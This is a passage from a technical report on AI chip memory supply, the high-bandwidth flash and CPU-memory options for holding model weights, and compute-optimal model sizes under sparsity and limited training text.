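| Rubin Ultra rack | 144 packages, second half of 2027 | 144 packages in 2028 (reported) |

The roadmap was accurate for Rubin, which uses an existing rack and a package with the same number of dies and memory stacks as its predecessor. Nvidia said in mid-2026 that production shipments would begin in the autumn, as planned. Bandwidth rose by 70% because Nvidia persuaded memory makers to run the pins faster than it had first specified. The plans that went wrong depended on a new kind of package, a new rack and a new memory generation all arriving together.

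An announced date for a new rack design is therefore best read as the earliest possible date. Blackwell, the first generation with 72-package racks, shipped late enough in 2024 that the older H200 became a stopgap, according to Epoch AI. Vendors also have a commercial reason not to announce delays, because customers who expect a delay may buy from a competitor. AMD's next generation, the MI500, is due in the second half of 2027, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin, Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design, Spec Issues*.

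Forecasts of a 147 TB domain in 2027 are at least a year too early and probably too large. Even with 384 GB per package, a Kyber rack with 144 packages would hold only 55 TB. Google's and Huawei's domains already exceed 55 TB, or will if they ship as announced, so the delay affects companies that depend on Nvidia more than it affects the industry as a whole.

### Who buys the world's HBM

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply by value in 2025, and a similar share of advanced packaging capacity. They used only about 12% of the most advanced logic chips, which also go into phones and computers. AI chip designers could outbid other industries for more logic, but hardly any HBM was going to other buyers. Memory and packaging were therefore the main limits on AI chip production that year.

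China is a separate case because of US export controls. Epoch AI's estimates attribute all but about 38% of the HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024 to these four companies. Epoch AI notes that the remainder fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before new controls took effect. Huawei has since announced its own HBM for the Atlas 950, so its roadmap depends on whether Chinese manufacturers can produce enough of it.

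Memory has also become the largest cost of an AI chip. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, estimates that its share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. According to Epoch AI, the later share could be from 54% to 73% if the costs of all components were at the extremes of their likely ranges. Spending on HBM rose from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025, which accounts for about two thirds of the total increase in component spending. These figures cover only the accelerator's components, not networking, cooling, buildings or the designer's profit.

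TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by 50 to 60% in 2027, which it says will not meet demand. If the computing power of newly sold AI chips keeps growing about 2.5-fold a year, the average chip sold in 2027 will have almost 40% less HBM per unit of computing power than one sold in 2026.

Bandwidth can grow faster than capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the total HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold per year. If manufacturers shipped 55% more bits in a year and switched entirely from HBM3E to HBM4, total bandwidth would grow about 4.3-fold. But they can make that switch only once, and the next one, from HBM4 to HBM4E, brings a smaller gain.

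New factories will take years to relieve the shortage. Kwon (2026) reports in the Korean outlet iNews24 that SK hynix plans to double its memory production capacity over five years, which is only about 15% a year. Manufacturers can convert lines from ordinary memory to HBM more quickly, but HBM needs roughly three times as much silicon per bit, so each conversion worsens the shortage for phones, computers and servers. TrendForce forecasts that the whole memory market will grow from $889 billion in 2026 to more than $1.28 trillion in 2027, with prices still rising.

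Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* predicts that advanced logic will become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as Rubin and other chips move to a newer manufacturing process and AI takes a larger share of its output. If so, growth in the supply of training compute would slow along with growth in the supply of memory.

### What scarcity does to model size

The investment research firm Bernstein expects the price of HBM4 to triple to $53 per GB and a Vera Rubin rack to cost $9.1 million, according to a headline in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. At that price, the rack's 20.7 TB of HBM costs about $1.1 million, or 12% of the rack's price. If Nvidia passes on only the extra cost, the tripling adds about $730,000 to the price of the rack, or 8% of the total.

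Storing a larger model is cheap by comparison. At $53 per GB, each additional trillion FP4 parameters needs $26,500 of HBM per copy, and a 20-trillion-parameter model needs $530,000. Total HBM supply isn't a limit either. AI chip designers bought roughly $32 billion of HBM in 2025. At a third of Bernstein's price, that would be 1.8 million TB, enough for about 180,000 copies of the 20-trillion-parameter model, which is far more than any company would need.

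The main drawback of a larger model is that its weights leave less memory for the cache. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei have a total HBM bandwidth of 68 to 75 million TB per second. Suppose all of that bandwidth were in racks like the GB300 with their memory full, and each agent had a context of 100,000 tokens, a cache like DeepSeek-V3's and a speed of 80 tokens per second, with three tokens per pass. The racks could then run about 350 million agents at once on a model the size of Kimi K3, whose weights take up 7% of a rack's memory. They could run about 190 million on a model with 20 trillion parameters, whose weights take up half.

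Both numbers are far too high, because most shipped chips are in smaller servers, many are used for training, and none reach their rated bandwidth. The ratio between them is more reliable. A model seven times as large would serve a little over half as many agents, so each agent would cost nearly twice as much in hardware. A developer could justify that cost if the larger model were sufficiently better. Compressed caches would reduce the cost difference when arithmetic, rather than memory, limits the number of agents served.

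When chips are short, however, a developer may be unable to buy more racks at any price for months, and has to divide the racks it has among running large models, serving more users and training. The larger model then has to be worth more than any other use of those racks, as with GPT-4.5. Li (2026) suggests in the DigiTimes article *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs* that less memory per GPU could lead cloud providers to reconsider how many GPUs they need for large models.

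The shortage also affects the slower memory that operators use to offload data from HBM. According to TrendForce, Nvidia has halved the CPU memory on its Vera Rubin modules because it expects supply to remain tight through 2027. Nvidia had planned 75 TB of fast memory per rack, with about 54 TB attached to the CPUs, so the cut removes about 27 TB, more than the rack's entire HBM. Operators who wanted to keep idle caches in CPU memory will have to recompute more of them or move them to flash storage. Manufacturers are also trying to make flash fast enough to hold model weights.

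## Simulated and early designs that keep weights outside high-bandwidth memory

HBM capacity limits the size of a model only if all of its weights have to stay in HBM. Engineers have proposed keeping them in stacked flash memory, in the CPUs' memory or in a pool that several accelerators share. All three have far more room than HBM, but serving a large batch means reading nearly every weight at every step, and most of these memories are too slow for that. Stacked flash comes closest to being fast enough. By 2030, it might let one rack serve a model two to four times as large as the rack's HBM can hold, at about 20 tokens per second.

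### How many experts a batch uses

A mixture of experts seems well suited to a second, slower memory, because most of its weights are idle for any one token. Experts hold 94 to 99% of the weights in the large models that *Beyond Capacity* (Kim, Jin and Kim, 2026) surveys. Kimi K3's active parameters take up 52 GB in FP4, which a GB300 rack could fetch from its CPU memory in about 4 ms.

Batching weakens this argument because a large batch uses nearly all the experts. The table shows the share of experts in use for four models, calculated with the earlier formula and assuming that all experts are equally likely to be chosen. The brackets give the number of experts each token uses.

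| Tokens in the batch | Llama 4 Maverick (1 of 128) | Kimi K3 (16 of 896) | DeepSeek-V3 (8 of 256) | Qwen3-235B (8 of 128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 3% | 6% |
| 4 | 3% | 7% | 12% | 23% |
| 16 | 12% | 25% | 40% | 64% |
| 64 | 39% | 68% | 87% | 98% |
| 256 | 87% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A pass over 256 tokens needs practically all of K3's weights, and reading 1.4 TB from CPU memory would take 100 ms, which is too long for a service that has 37.5 ms per pass. Speculative decoding makes this harder to avoid, because each user then contributes several tokens to every pass. Real routers favour some experts over others, so a few may stay idle even in a large batch, but an operator can't count on many doing so.

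A second memory therefore needs high bandwidth as well as capacity, unless the operator keeps batches very small.

### High-bandwidth flash

High-bandwidth flash (HBF) stacks flash chips the way HBM stacks ordinary memory chips. Flash stores far more per chip and keeps its data without power. In Ma and Patterson's ballpark comparison, one HBF stack holds 512 GB and delivers 1,638 GB per second. An HBM4 stack has the same bandwidth but about a tenth of the capacity, so reading a full HBF stack takes about 11 times as long (313 ms against 29 ms).

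Flash also takes microseconds to start a read, compared with about 0.1 microseconds for HBM, and delivers data in pages of about 4,096 bytes. To reach high bandwidth, a chip has to read thousands of pages in parallel. Writing is much slower than reading, and each block wears out after a limited number of erasures. Ma and Patterson conclude that high-bandwidth flash (HBF) can't replace all HBM but suits data that rarely changes, such as weights.

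Flash wears even when the weights stored in it never change, as *FLINT* (Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues, 2026, most of them at Huawei) explains. Each read slightly disturbs the other pages in the same block, so after about a million reads the controller has to copy the data elsewhere and erase the block. A block has 1,024 pages, so a model that reads all of them at every step forces an erasure after roughly 1,000 steps. In the simulations, flash that survives 100,000 erasures would last 29 days on average at 50 tokens per second. To last eight years, it would have to survive 10 million. Vendors have not published an endurance figure for HBF.

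HBF is not yet on sale. Sandisk and SK hynix published a specification in August 2026 through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs (Hsiao, 2026, *Sandisk and SK Hynix release HBF spec to advance AI memory standard*). It covers stacks of up to 512 GB in three speed grades, from about 0.4 to 3.0 TB per second, according to TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash*. Sandisk has finished designing its first HBF chip and plans to release samples in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Sandisk спроектировала первый кристалл HBF и готовит выпуск образцов в 2027 году* (2026).

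### Simulations of accelerators with flash

Besides *FLINT* and *Beyond Capacity*, 2026 papers that simulate accelerators with HBF include *FlashAccel* (Wang, Xue and colleagues) and *TileLens* (Ju, Chung and colleagues).

| Study | Flash per package | Baseline | Models and workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliveira and colleagues | 4 TB | B200-class packages with HBM only, 4 to 8 per model | Six models up to 1.6 trillion parameters, 128,000-token contexts | 2.2x throughput per GPU |
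| Wang and colleagues | 1.15 TB | Server with eight H200s | Four models up to 671 billion parameters, 8,000- to 15,000-token prompts | 2.5x throughput per GPU at 10 tokens/s per user |
| Ju and colleagues | Not compared on capacity | GPU with HBM only | Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.1 70B | 1.6 to 6.7x slower with ordinary data layouts, within 10% with a new one |
| Kim and colleagues | 1 TB | Another flash design | Five mixture-of-experts models, mostly 1,000-token prompts | 1.9x throughput |

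The gain in Oliveira and colleagues' study comes mainly from removing the time GPUs spend waiting for each other. With one user, a token uses only a few experts, so some packages have much more to read than others, and the rest wait for them at the end of each layer. In the baseline, packages spent 74 to 85% of decoding time waiting with one user, but only 22% with 64. A single package with flash avoids this wait because it holds the whole model, but its lead shrinks as the batch grows.

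That study also counted how many packages each system needs to serve 64 users at 20 tokens per second. For Kimi K2, the flash design needed 16 packages and the HBM-only baseline needed 96. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest model tested, the flash design needed more packages than the baseline, 16 compared with 6. A smaller flash system missed the speed target by only 0.7 ms per token, but V4-Pro's small cache also meant that the baseline already had enough memory. Newer models with compressed caches may gain less from flash than the average suggests.

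Wang and colleagues find a different benefit, larger batches. An eight-H200 server can hold the weights of Llama 3.1 405B plus the caches of 30 users with long agentic sessions. Adding flash raises this to as many as 110 users at 20 tokens per second. But a simulated system with only four flash-equipped GPUs had too little bandwidth to reach that speed, despite the added capacity. Loading the model's weights alone took more than 50 ms.

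Both results depend on software and circuits that make good use of the flash. Wang and colleagues' design lost 65% of its throughput without its special data layouts and prefetching, which made it slower than the GPU that had no flash. One reason, according to Ju and colleagues, is that GPUs multiply matrices in small tiles, and a tile may need only 128 bytes from each row or column. A flash page holds 4,096 bytes, so with an ordinary layout the chip reads 32 times as much data as such a tile needs. Storing a small square of the matrix in each page avoids this waste.

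These studies can show whether a design would work if the flash performed as assumed, and which problems would remain, but not whether manufacturers will reach those specifications. The assumed delay before a read ranges from 2 to 5 microseconds, and the assumed capacity from 192 to 512 GB per stack. Prices are unknown. The GPU simulations are better supported, since Kim and colleagues, for example, measured the arithmetic on a real H100.

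The baselines are also small, and none spreads a model over a 72-package rack, where capacity is much less scarce. Kimi K3 leaves most of the HBM in such a rack free, so moving its weights to flash would add little room for caches.

### CPU memory and shared pools

CPU memory has the advantage that it already exists. In *DAK*, Lin, Guo and Lin (2026) measured how well a GPU can read weights directly from it on two machines. In Nvidia's Grace Hopper, the GPU reads its own HBM at 4 TB per second and the CPU's memory at 0.45 TB per second. In the other machine, a workstation, the GPU reads its own memory at 1.8 TB per second and the CPU's memory, over a standard PCIe connection, at only 0.064 TB per second.

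If the GPU reads both memories at the same time, it can fetch a small share of the weights from the CPU without slowing down. Beyond that share, the link limits the reading speed. The table shows the slowdown these speeds imply for reading all the weights, compared with keeping them all in the GPU's memory.

| Share of weights in CPU memory | Grace Hopper | PCIe workstation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 2.8x |
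| 20% | 1.8x | 5.6x |
| 50% | 4.4x | 14x |
| 100% | 8.9x | 28x |

Lin and colleagues reached 3.3 TB per second, about three quarters of the theoretical maximum, on Grace Hopper with 10% of the weights in CPU memory. Older programs, which copy weights into HBM before using them, were 1.5 to 5 times slower than the new method on that machine. On the workstation, the new method's advantage disappeared once more than 40% of the weights were in CPU memory, because the link limited the speed of every program. The tests used dense models with at most 30 billion parameters.

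A mixture of experts could do better with few users, because only the chosen experts' weights have to cross the link. Kim and colleagues tested this for Qwen3-235B, using measured times for an H100 and its host CPU. Even with the best division of work between the two, generating a token took 8 to 12 times as long as in their simulated flash design.

Pooled-memory designs put cheaper memory behind a fast bridge chip that several GPUs share. *FengHuang*, a proposal from Microsoft Research, uses LPDDR6, a relative of the memory in phones. In its simulations, four GPUs with a shared pool matched or beat an eight-H200 server on GPT-3, Grok-1 and Qwen3-235B and needed up to 93% less local memory. This result assumes that each GPU can read the pool about as fast as its own HBM. A GB300 package reads HBM about nine times faster than it can receive data over NVLink, so the bridge would need much faster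 links than today's racks have.

### Experts in on-chip memory

Nvidia also sells a system that gives up memory capacity for speed. It is based on chips from the startup Groq, whose technology Nvidia licensed for $20 billion. These chips, called LPUs, keep data in SRAM, which is memory on the compute die. Each LPU has only 500 MB of SRAM but reads it at 150 TB per second, so reading all of it takes about 3 microseconds. A Groq 3 LPX rack has 256 LPUs with 128 GB of SRAM in total, according to Nvidia. The rack has 67 times the memory bandwidth of a GB300 rack but less than 1% of the capacity.

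Ma and Patterson note that both Groq and Cerebras, another maker of SRAM-based chips, later had to add external memory as models outgrew the SRAM on their chips. Nvidia addresses this limit by splitting decoding between GPUs, which keep the caches in HBM and compute attention, and LPUs, which hold the experts and compute the feed-forward layers. Patel and colleagues explain that this leaves all of a GPU's HBM for the cache, so it can serve more users and send more tokens to each expert. But every token must travel to the LPUs and back in each layer over the slower network between racks, and this traffic can become the bottleneck.

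NVIDIA says the LPX rack is in full production. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* reports that Artificial Analysis measured 3,401 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B with a context of 100,000 tokens, about four times as fast as the nearest rival. But that model has only about 31 billion parameters. In FP8, Kimi K3 would fill the SRAM of 22 LPX racks.

Such a system runs a model faster but does not allow a larger one. Its chips also relieve the supply problem, because they need neither HBM nor the advanced manufacturing process that limits GPU production. Nvidia plans to stack ordinary memory directly on a later LPU, the LP40, which would increase capacity per chip but reduce speed somewhat.

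### How much the ceiling could rise before 2030

Storing weights in a second memory raises the maximum model size only as far as that memory's bandwidth allows. The table assumes one 72-package rack that serves a large batch, reads every weight once per pass and gets three tokens from each pass. The caches stay in HBM. For flash, each package has eight 512 GB stacks, so the rack can store 590 trillion FP4 parameters.

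| Where the weights are | Bandwidth per rack | FP4 ceiling at 80 tokens/s | FP4 ceiling at 20 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU memory of a GB300 rack | 14 TB/s | 1 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Shared pool at today's NVLink speed | 65 TB/s | 5 trillion | 19 trillion |
| Flash, slowest grade | 230 TB/s | 17 trillion | 69 trillion |
| Flash, at speeds Oliveira and colleagues simulated | 140–260 TB/s | 10–19 trillion | 41–78 trillion |
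| Flash, 1.6 TB/s per stack | 920 TB/s | 69 trillion | 280 trillion |
| Flash, fastest grade | 1,730 TB/s | 130 trillion | 520 trillion |

For comparison, a GB300 rack that uses half of its HBM for weights can hold 20 trillion parameters. CPU memory and a memory pool running at NVLink speed could add little to that, though both remain useful for storing idle caches.

The simulated speeds are the best guide to what early flash hardware might deliver. Oliveira and colleagues assumed stacks rated at 1 TB per second, but their simulated chip used only 24 to 45% of that on mixture-of-experts models. At those speeds, flash would raise the ceiling two- to fourfold at 20 tokens per second but would not raise it at 80. Stacks of the fastest grade could do much better if chips could use their bandwidth. They would also need more power, since flash takes about 2.7 times as much energy per bit read as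 HBM, according to Wang and colleagues.

A pipeline of seven GB300 racks can already serve a model with 140 trillion parameters at 20 tokens per second using HBM alone, a larger model than one rack could serve at the simulated flash speeds. Flash would mainly reduce the number of racks such a model needs, making it cheaper to run.

The timing is also uncertain. Samples are due in 2027, so racks with flash could arrive in 2028 or 2029, but they would need a new kind of package and a new kind of memory at once, the same combination that caused trouble for Nvidia's Rubin Ultra plans. In *New HBF spec outlines tech that can give GPUs terabytes of extra*, Shilov (2026) also questions how much interest there is in the standard. A developer planning a model for 2028 could not safely assume that flash will be available to serve it.

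## How large a model the available training compute calls for

A developer with enough compute for 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations of pretraining gets the lowest loss from a model with about 1.3 trillion active parameters. At a sparsity ratio of 8x, that model has about 10 trillion parameters in total, half as many as one GB300 rack can serve at 80 tokens per second. A sparser model would be larger, and the best model might also be larger if the developer has run out of new text.

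### The compute-optimal size

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two and the backward pass about four more. For $N_a$ active parameters and $D$ training tokens, the compute is therefore

$$C \approx 6 \, N_a D.$$

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, checked this rule against a detailed count for mixture-of-experts models and found that the two agreed closely at every sparsity level. They assumed a context of 2,048 tokens, and longer contexts add attention arithmetic that the rule leaves out.

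If the best model sees $r$ tokens per active parameter, then $D = rN_a$ and

$$N_a = \sqrt{\frac{C}{6r}}.$$

With $C$ = 1.3 × 10²⁷ and $r$ = 120, this gives 1.34 trillion active parameters and about 160 trillion training tokens. Multiplying by a sparsity ratio of 8 gives 10.7 trillion total parameters.

The compute figure is Nesov's estimate for the largest models of 2026. It corresponds to 200,000 H100s running for three months in FP8 at 40% of their rated speed. Because of the square root, doubling the active parameters takes four times the compute, and a ratio $r$ that is four times too low makes the estimated size only twice too large.

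### Where the ratio comes from

Researchers find $r$ by training many small models and fitting a formula to their losses. The standard one is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $E$ is the loss that no model can avoid, the second term is the cost of having too few parameters, and the third is the cost of having too little data. With fixed compute, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens, so the second term shrinks while the third grows. The loss is lowest where $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) points out that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as compute grows only if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal. Otherwise it changes in proportion to $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$.

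The formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper, which found that parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate. It estimated that the best dense model for 10²⁵ operations would have 280 billion parameters and train on 6.8 trillion tokens, or 24 tokens per parameter. But the ratio depends on the training text and the fitting method. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compares two of the Chinchilla paper's estimates of the best size for 5.76 × 10²³ operations. One is 40 billion parameters, which implies about 60 tokens per parameter. The other, for a different dataset, is 73 billion, which implies about 18.

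Nesov starts from a later estimate by Meta. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained dense models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations each. Extrapolating to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. The largest budget in the experiments was 3,800 times smaller than 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and is 130,000 times smaller than a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷.

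### How sparsity changes the optimum

Abnar and colleagues measured how the best size of a mixture-of-experts model changes with sparsity, the share of experts that are inactive. They trained models with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ operations, varied sparsity from 0 to 98%, and fitted a smooth surface to the losses. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. As sparsity increased, the best total number of parameters rose and the best number of active parameters fell. With fewer active parameters, each token takes less compute, so the model can train on more tokens within the same budget, while the additional experts let it store more of what it learns.

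Nesov reads two numbers off the charts in that study. A model with 8x sparsity does as well as a dense one trained with about 3 times the compute, and its best ratio of tokens to active parameters is also about 3 times higher. At 30x, both factors are about 6. Multiplying Meta's ratio of roughly 40 by these factors gives 120 and 240. For 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, the best sizes are then:

| Sparsity ratio | Tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens |
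|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 40 | 2.3 trillion | 2.3 trillion | 93 trillion |
| 8x | 120 | 1.3 trillion | 10.7 trillion | 160 trillion |
| 30x | 240 | 0.95 trillion | 28.5 trillion | 230 trillion |

The same compute therefore suits a model of 2 trillion or 28 trillion parameters, depending on its sparsity. Compute limits the active parameters, but a developer can always use spare memory to add experts, with diminishing returns. Going from 8x to 30x sparsity makes the model 2.7 times as large and helps about as much as doubling the compute, but the model would no longer fit in half of a GB300 rack's HBM.

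Two other studies also found that sparser models make better use of training compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) kept the arithmetic per token fixed, increased the number of experts and tested budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The sparsest setting, with 0.8% of the experts active, always had the lowest loss, and the advantage over dense models grew with the budget. In new training runs at five budgets, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found the same shifts in total and active size as Abnar and colleagues.

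None of these experiments came near frontier scale. The largest budget in Abnar and colleagues' study is more than a million times smaller than 1.3 × 10²⁷. Their formula for the loss explained 99% of the variation in the data used to fit it, but only 68% for held-out models with 98% of experts inactive. The study also did not account for memory use or traffic between experts, both of which may rise with sparsity. At equal loss, sparser models did worse on reading comprehension, though not on most other tasks.

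The advice changes when memory limits the total size. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) estimates that a 30-billion-parameter model reaches its lowest loss with 40% of its parameters active, and a 671-billion-parameter model with 22%. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, activates under 6%. These estimates are consistent with the other studies because they hold total size fixed and let compute vary. Abnar and colleagues likewise found that, for a given total size, a larger compute budget favours a denser model.

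A model's sparsity is therefore a clue to whether its developer is limited by compute or by memory. A developer with plenty of compute and little memory should build a fairly dense model, but the largest open models have sparsity ratios of 25x to 33x. Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters would be the best size for a training run of only about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations. That suggests a shortage of compute, or a wish to keep serving costs low, rather than a shortage of memory.

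Developers also often build models smaller than the compute-optimal size, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to serve. Nvidia trained its 550-billion-parameter model on 364 tokens per active parameter, about three times the compute-optimal ratio of 120 for 8x sparsity. The compute-optimal size for its training run of about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations was roughly 95 billion active parameters, but the model has 55 billion. The compute-optimal size is therefore better treated as an upper estimate of what developers will build with a given compute budget, as long as they have enough training text.

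### Whether the ratio stays constant

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, dispute the constant ratio of tokens to parameters. They trained about 1,000 dense models, using roughly 3 million H100-hours, and fitted a scaling law called Farseer. The Chinchilla formula assumes that extra data helps models of every size at the same rate, but in Farseer the exponent $\beta$, which sets that rate, falls as the model grows, from about 0.31 at 1 billion parameters to 0.19 at 10 billion by their published coefficients. Larger models therefore need more text per parameter, and the best ratio rises steadily with compute. Li and colleagues consider the usual figure of 20 tokens per parameter valid only for budgets of about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations.

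Farseer predicts larger runs better than the Chinchilla formula does. On test runs beyond the fitted range, including a model of 25.1 billion parameters, its average error was 0.50%, against 2.68% for Chinchilla. But a dense model optimal for 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations would be about 90 times larger than that test model. Li and colleagues point out that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 trained on many more than 20 tokens per parameter, as Farseer predicts. This is weak support, because developers also overtrain models to make them cheaper to serve.

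*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits Farseer's data with fixed exponents and gets a constant ratio of about 21 tokens per parameter. The fit excludes about a fifth of the runs, those with the highest loss, as undertrained. The fixed exponents guarantee a constant ratio, so this result shows only that such a ratio can describe the data.

If Farseer is right, the best models are smaller than the table suggests. If the true ratio at 8x sparsity were 240 instead of 120, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations would call for 7.6 trillion total parameters instead of 10.7 trillion, and about 230 trillion tokens of text. At a ratio of 480, the best size would be 5.4 trillion parameters. A rising ratio thus makes memory less likely to be the binding limit and text more likely to run short.

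### When unique text runs out

Nesov assumes that a developer can collect up to 200 trillion tokens of unique data, perhaps half of it text. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations at 8x sparsity stays below that limit. A run of 6 × 10²⁷ operations would ideally train 2.9 trillion active parameters on 350 trillion tokens, 1.7 times the limit.

Training compute equals six times active parameters times tokens, so a developer who has no more new text must add parameters or repeat text to use all the available compute. Without repetition, the model would have 5 trillion active parameters. If repeated text were as good as new text, the model could stay at 2.9 trillion and train on the data 1.7 times.

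If a run needs $k$ times as much text as exists, Nesov's compromise is to make the model $\sqrt{k}$ times larger and pass over the data $\sqrt{k}$ times. In this example, that gives 3.8 trillion active parameters, 30 trillion total parameters and 1.3 passes. Under this rule, the active size grows as $C^{3/4}$ instead of $C^{1/2}$, so ten times the compute calls for 5.6 times as many active parameters instead of 3.2 times. Sparser models need more text, which worsens the shortage. At 30x sparsity, the same run would ideally use 490 trillion tokens.

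The rule is a loose reading of a study by Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They trained hundreds of dense models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes. In their formula, repeated tokens reduce the loss as much as new ones but also add a penalty for overfitting, which means memorising the training text instead of learning general patterns. In its simplest form the penalty is

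$$P \times R \times \frac{N}{U},$$

where $R$ is the number of extra passes, $N$ the number of parameters, $U$ the number of unique tokens and $P$ a fitted constant. In their most detailed version, each extra pass does more damage than the one before. Above some compute budget, more repetition therefore makes the model worse, and the best choice is a larger model with fewer passes.

Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the models that different formulas recommend. The table also includes the model that Nesov's equal split would recommend, which nobody trained. The calculation for that model starts from the second column, which counts repeated text as new.

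| Unique tokens and compute | Repeats treated as new text | Lovelace and colleagues' formula | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ | 280 million parameters, 12 passes, perplexity 25.3 | 700 million, 5 passes, 22.9 | 970 million, 3.5 passes |
| 500 million, 1 × 10¹⁹ | 390 million parameters, 8 passes, perplexity 19.0 | 700 million, 5 passes, 18.5 | 1.1 billion, 2.8 passes |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ | 700 million parameters, 10 passes, perplexity 20.4 | 2.2 billion, 3 passes, 17.7 | 2.2 billion, 3.2 passes |

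The larger models performed better in every comparison. The equal split matches the formula in the third case and gives a model 1.4 to 1.6 times the size the formula gives in the other two, so it is a fair rule of thumb for this range.

The earlier paper *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* instead recommended smaller models and more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to that study's baseline, which used coefficients from another team's training runs and explained only 71% of the variation among the study's own single-pass runs. After they refitted the baseline, it explained 99%, and the two analyses agreed.

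There are two reasons to doubt that a shortage of text will enlarge frontier models as much as Nesov assumes. One is that developers can reduce overfitting. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, and raising it to ten times the usual strength cut the penalty by about 70% in experiments by Lovelace and colleagues. With 500 million unique tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, the best model under normal weight decay had 5 billion parameters and reached a perplexity of 18.2. Under strong weight decay, a model half that size with twice as many passes over the data reached 16.6.

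The other reason is that the shortages in these experiments were much more severe, with runs that needed 8 to 12 times more text than they had. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) describes training eight models of 14 million to 2 billion parameters on the same billion tokens. Larger models reached their lowest loss after fewer passes, 15.3 at 127 million parameters and 3.6 at 2 billion. But a second pass was worth as much as new text at every size. The best number of passes was roughly $4.5\,(U/N)^{0.51}$, where $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $N$ the number of parameters. For a model with 2.9 trillion active and 23 trillion total parameters and 200 trillion unique tokens, this gives about 39 passes if only active parameters count and 14 if all of them do. A developer who needs 1.7 passes could probably repeat the text and keep the smaller model.

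All of this extrapolates from small, mostly dense models. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm that their exponents hold at frontier scale. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) also warns that the best number of repetitions for a small model may not be the best for a larger one. For a run of 6 × 10²⁷ operations, 2.9 to 3.8 trillion active parameters covers both possibilities.

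### How much compute the largest runs use

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That much compute would suit a model with about 0.8 trillion active parameters and 6.7 trillion total parameters at 8x sparsity. Pretraining probably used less, because the total likely includes reinforcement learning. Most leading developers no longer publish their compute, so larger runs may exist. Nesov inferred his figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ from the chips that companies own.

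Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a likely range of 4- to 6-fold. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that total installed capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

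These rates lead to quite different model sizes. The table shows how fast the compute-optimal number of active parameters grows at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, first when there is enough text and then with the equal split.

| Annual growth in training compute | Growth in active parameters, enough text | Growth in active parameters, text short |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 1.6x | 2.0x |
| 3.3x | 1.8x | 2.4x |
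| 5x | 2.2x | 3.3x |

Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply only if they use a larger share of the chips or run for longer, and neither can go on forever. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. It expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, with a likely range of 2025 to 2029, and sees little economic sense in longer runs. If training compute were growing 5-fold and a third of that growth came from longer runs, the rate would fall to about 3-fold once runs stopped getting longer.

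Growth in chip supply may not have slowed for good. Epoch AI notes that any slowdown since 2024 isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. As another sign of faster growth, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

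The size of individual data centres shows more directly how much compute one run could use. The size of the largest has doubled every seven months since 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. The table uses Epoch AI's capacities and dates. The last column assumes that a developer uses the whole site for three months at 40% of its FP8 speed.

| Date | Site | Capacity in H100 equivalents | Operations in three months |
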